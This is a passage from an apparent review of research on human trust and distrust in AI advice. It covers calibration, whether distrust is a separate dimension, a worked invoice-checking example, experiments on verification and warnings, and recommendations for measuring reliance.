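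But Peters and Visser compare a general fall in trust with distrust directed only at wrong answers. A general rise in distrust would also make people rely less on everything, while a fall in trust limited to wrong answers would prevent misuse without causing disuse. Their argument depends on whether people can tell good answers from bad ones, and either trust or distrust could vary with the quality of the answer. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau are more cautious in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026). They point out that someone who could always recognize a wrong answer probably wouldn't need the AI. They also cite a warning that distrust can make people ignore correct information, and that it may be better to encourage people to pause before they accept or reject anything.

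### Poems and references

Scharowski and colleagues apply the two-by-two table from the 1998 article to a chatbot that writes good poems but gives unreliable scientific references.

| Trust | Distrust | The user's experience | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Has never used a chatbot | No basis yet for either attitude |
| High | Low | Has seen many good poems | Uses it well for poems, but may accept false references |
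| Low | High | Has been disappointed by false references | Checks references or avoids the chatbot, and may miss out on the poems |
| High | High | Has seen both | Uses it for poems and double-checks every reference |

They consider the last user the best calibrated, which is true of the user they describe, but the two scores don't show it. Someone who is sure the references are correct and suspects every poem of being stolen could also have high trust and high distrust, and would be wrong about both tasks. Whether researchers prefer a one- or two-dimensional model, they have to ask about poems and references separately to find out whether users are calibrated.

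### What distrust should match

People who call for well-calibrated distrust rarely say what it should match. The simplest candidate is the system's error rate. A system that is right 88% of the time is wrong 12% of the time, so its accuracy already determines its error rate. If distrust should match only the error rate, then well-calibrated distrust is the reverse of well-calibrated trust, and a second score is unnecessary.

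Distrust could instead match the harm that errors do. An error rate of 2% may be fine for film recommendations and unacceptable for drug doses. Freel and colleagues (2025) note that people may tolerate minor misclassifications, while a failure with high stakes can damage their confidence permanently. In economic terms, checking an answer is worthwhile if

probability of an error × cost of the error > cost of checking

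If checking takes one minute and 2% of answers are wrong, people should check when an error would lose them more than 50 minutes. That loss depends on the situation as well as the system, so a person can follow this rule with only one attitude toward the system. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) also concludes, from interviews, that stakes change how much trust people need before they act but don't create a separate dimension. One participant used AI drafts for unimportant work but compared specialized answers with academic sources when accuracy mattered.

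People's reactions to harm can also make them less accurate. In *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, Setionago (2026) reports on a study in which people distrusted a lie-detection system more when it was more certain that someone was lying. Their distrust made the final judgments less accurate. They may have had a good moral reason not to accuse anyone, but their distrust didn't match the system's error rate.

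If distrust is a separate dimension, people can calibrate it to the intent behind a system's use. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that people have good reason to distrust a system that someone uses against their interests, even if it is well designed. For example, an insurer might use very accurate software to find customers who will accept less than they are owed. A customer could be right to trust the software's predictions but distrust how the insurer uses them. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review, lists surveillance, manipulation and threats to people's autonomy among the main sources of distrust, and finds that distrust of a company or government carries over to the AI it uses.

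This is probably the best case for a second dimension, since greater accuracy would only make the insurer's software more effective against the customer. A critic could reply that the customer distrusts the insurer, not the software, but people don't always separate the two. One participant in the Chinese interviews distrusted generative AI in general because companies had trained it on artists' work without permission. Someone who objects to how a company trained its chatbot may decide not to use it, but the objection isn't a reason to check particular answers, because it isn't evidence about which ones are wrong.

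Finally, distrust could match how much a system's reliability varies from task to task. Two systems can both be right 88% of the time overall, even if one is equally reliable on every task and the other is nearly always right on some tasks but right barely more than half the time on others. Users of the second system have more to gain from knowing when to be wary of it.

### An example with invoices

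Suppose an office uses software to copy the amounts from 1,000 invoices. It gets 95% of the 800 printed invoices right and 60% of the 200 handwritten ones. It therefore makes 40 errors on printed invoices and 80 on handwritten ones, or 120 in total. The table assumes that a check always catches an error.

| What the worker does | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 120 |
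| Checks 200 printed invoices | 10 | 110 |
| Checks 200 invoices at random | 24 | 96 |
| Checks the 200 handwritten invoices | 80 | 40 |

Three of the four workers do the same number of checks, and so arguably distrust the software equally, but their results are very different because they check different invoices. A worker checking at random would have to check about 667 invoices to get down to 40 errors. This supports Peters and Visser's point that general caution is an inefficient way to prevent misuse.

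Jacovi and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that is right only 50% of the time. If an explanation shows which cases the model tends to get right, people have reason to trust it on those cases. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but people can now predict its errors. In the researchers' view, trusting a model to be correct depends on knowing what distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones, not on its overall accuracy.

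If checks catch only 70% of errors, checking the handwritten invoices leaves 64 errors, compared with about 103 when checking at random. The software is eight times as likely to be wrong about a handwritten invoice as a printed one, so the worker should check handwritten ones first unless an error on a printed invoice costs more than eight times as much.

### One belief and two decisions

A defender of one dimension can say that the best worker simply trusts the software more for printed invoices than for handwritten ones. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis made the same kind of argument about trust in colleagues.

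The usual reply is that trust and distrust affect different decisions. Trust might determine whether people use a system, and distrust whether they check it. A worker could then use the software for every invoice because of high trust and check 200 of them because of distrust. Peters and Visser mention a related suggestion from Benamati, Serva and Fuller, who had used people's intention to use online banking as the outcome of both attitudes but thought monitoring might be a better outcome for distrust.

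But a single belief can guide both decisions if people have two cut-offs. Suppose a worker uses the software wherever it is right more than half the time, and checks it wherever it is right less than 90% of the time. The worker will accept printed invoices without checking, use the software for handwritten ones and check the results, and do by hand a third kind that the software gets right only 30% of the time. Using and checking are separate decisions, although the worker has only one belief about the software for each kind of invoice.

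To show that distrust has a role of its own, researchers would need people who agree on how often a system is right on a task and how serious its errors would be, but who check it more or less often depending on how much they distrust it. Peters and colleagues suggest this could be expected because some doubt may be an intuition that people can't put into words. Such doubt might affect what people do without affecting their estimate of the system's accuracy.

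They looked for signs of such doubt in people's visual attention. In their second experiment, 49 students saw pairs of geometric shapes with labels that supposedly came from an AI. The shapes appeared a fraction of a second apart, and the students judged which came first, from which the researchers estimated how much attention each shape received. If people sense errors, mislabelled shapes should attract more attention, but they didn't, though in the first experiment the difficulty of a shape affected the attention it got. The students' total capacity for attention was lower when the labels were wrong, but this didn't seem to help them judge the labels.

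### Trust and checking

*The Decision to Verify* shows how well a trust score alone can predict people's checking of a chatbot's answers. Its 199 participants each answered six difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot, which was right on three and wrong on three. They could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Afterwards, they rated their general trust in chatbots on four items adapted from the Jian scale and its short version.

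People with more trust were more likely to accept the chatbot's answer whether it was right or wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of accepting a right answer by about 1.7 and a wrong one by about 2.0. The same increase divided the odds of visiting an ordinary web page by about 15. Trust was therefore strongly related to checking as well as to acceptance, which makes it harder to argue that checking reflects a separate distrust dimension. The study didn't measure distrust separately, so we can't tell whether a distrust score would have improved the predictions.

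Doubt about the particular question had a larger effect on acceptance. When people rated a question one standard deviation harder for the chatbot, their odds of having accepted its answer were about 6.5 times lower if the answer was wrong and about 4.7 times lower if it was right. Their doubts were only slightly better than their general trust at separating wrong answers from right ones. They gave these ratings after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already found a different answer.

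Participants' checking habits depended little on the question. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. These checks didn't predict accuracy, while consulting other AI tools did. The invoice example's assumption that checks catch every error is therefore unrealistic for questions like these, which the researchers chose partly because search results for them were misleading. People also accepted the chatbot's wrong answers more often when its style was warm and friendly. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, any trust that came from this style was unwarranted, because the style didn't make the answers more accurate.

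### Telling people to be sceptical

A more direct test is to make people more distrustful and see which advice they reject. Peters and Scharlau (2025) did this in *Interacting with fallible AI*, with 131 people in four small experiments. Participants classified either geometric shapes or images that might be real or AI-generated, first alone and later with advice from a simulated AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, then returned to 90%. Before receiving any advice, one group read that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. The other group read similar information and was also told to stay cautious and decide when to rely on the AI.

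| Instruction | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 85.9% | 46.0% |
| Be cautious | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The cautious group accepted slightly less advice, both right and wrong. Peters and Scharlau also compared how well each person could tell the two categories apart with and without advice. Wrong advice hurt performance about equally in both groups, but right advice helped the cautious group a little less. If anything, the instruction produced a little disuse without clearly preventing misuse.

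This doesn't show that distrust is useless, because the instruction may not have created distrust. The groups' ratings of trust and distrust didn't clearly differ. The correlations between these ratings and how people responded to the advice are more relevant. People with more distrust suffered less from wrong advice (.32) but also gained less from right advice (−.26). For trust the pattern was reversed (−.39 and .38). Distrust therefore behaved like low trust in this study, because it was associated with less reliance in general rather than with better choices about when to rely.

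Peters and Scharlau measured each attitude with a single question, and they suspect that some participants simply reversed their trust answer when they rated distrust. They conclude that their results neither support nor contradict the two-dimension model. Their account of how the attitudes changed over time doesn't settle the question either, because they report in the abstract that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, but report the opposite in the discussion.

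*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) has more encouraging results. In its third experiment, people judged whether images had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on images that were 60% dark. The table shows people's error rates on these images and on images that were 40% dark, where the advice was right.

| Group | 60% dark, first phase | 60% dark, second phase | 40% dark, first phase | 40% dark, second phase |
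|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with warning | 32% | 15% | 5% | 8% |
| AI without warning | 35% | 24% | 3% | 6% |
| No AI | 4% | 6% | 13% | 13% |

The warning made little difference at first, but in the second phase the warned group made 9 percentage points fewer errors on the images the AI had got wrong, and only 2 points more on the others. Unlike Peters and Scharlau's participants, they seem to have become more selective. But the AI's errors were all on one kind of image, so people could learn where to be careful, as the worker with handwritten invoices could. The warning may have helped them notice this pattern without making them distrustful in general.

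How often people see a warning may also matter. Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which disclaimers reduced misuse, perhaps because they stayed visible throughout.

### What studies should measure and report

Researchers should measure reliance separately from attitudes, whether they treat trust and distrust as one dimension or two. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a case-by-case decision. Trust and reliance can differ a lot. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because it made false statements and was weak at mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily because it was always available and they could ask questions anonymously. Making the AI more accurate would not necessarily change how much they use it.

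Researchers should also report separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several earlier experiments whose main outcome was whether people accepted wrong answers. By that measure alone, someone who rejects all advice looks perfectly calibrated. Recording what people would have answered without advice also helps, because some people who agree with the AI would have given the same answer anyway.

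If trust and distrust are one dimension, a calibration study needs one attitude score for each task and the system's accuracy on that task. The study should show whether people trust the system more on tasks where it is more accurate, and whether their trust changes when the system changes. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) adds that people's actions should match the risk of the task, and that neither a high nor a low trust score establishes good judgment.

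On the two-dimension model, the study should report trust and distrust separately for each task. It should also state in advance what distrust should match, such as harm or intent, and which behaviour it should predict. If that behaviour is checking, the study has to show that distrust predicts it among people who trust the system equally on the same task. Scharowski and colleagues also ask researchers to test whether the Jian scale works as expected in their own sample, or to share their data if the sample is too small for that test.

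Researchers who aren't sure which model is right can report the averages and standard deviations (SD) of both scores and the correlation r between them. Readers can then calculate the average combined score, and its variance is

(49 × SD_T² + 25 × SD_D² − 70 × r × SD_T × SD_D) / 144

For the video study, this gives a combined average of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.6. Nobody can recover separate trust and distrust scores from those two numbers.

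Studies of checking should measure more than how much people check. *Alignment Debt* (2025) distinguishes whether people check at all from how many sources they consult. Whether they check at all matters because many people never do. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey in which 66% of employees said they trust AI output without checking it. But neither measure shows whether people check the right answers. To find out, researchers can compare the share of wrong outputs that people check with the share of correct ones. The worker who checks 200 invoices at random checks 20% of the wrong amounts and 20% of the correct ones, while the worker who checks the handwritten invoices checks 67% of the wrong amounts and only 14% of the correct ones.
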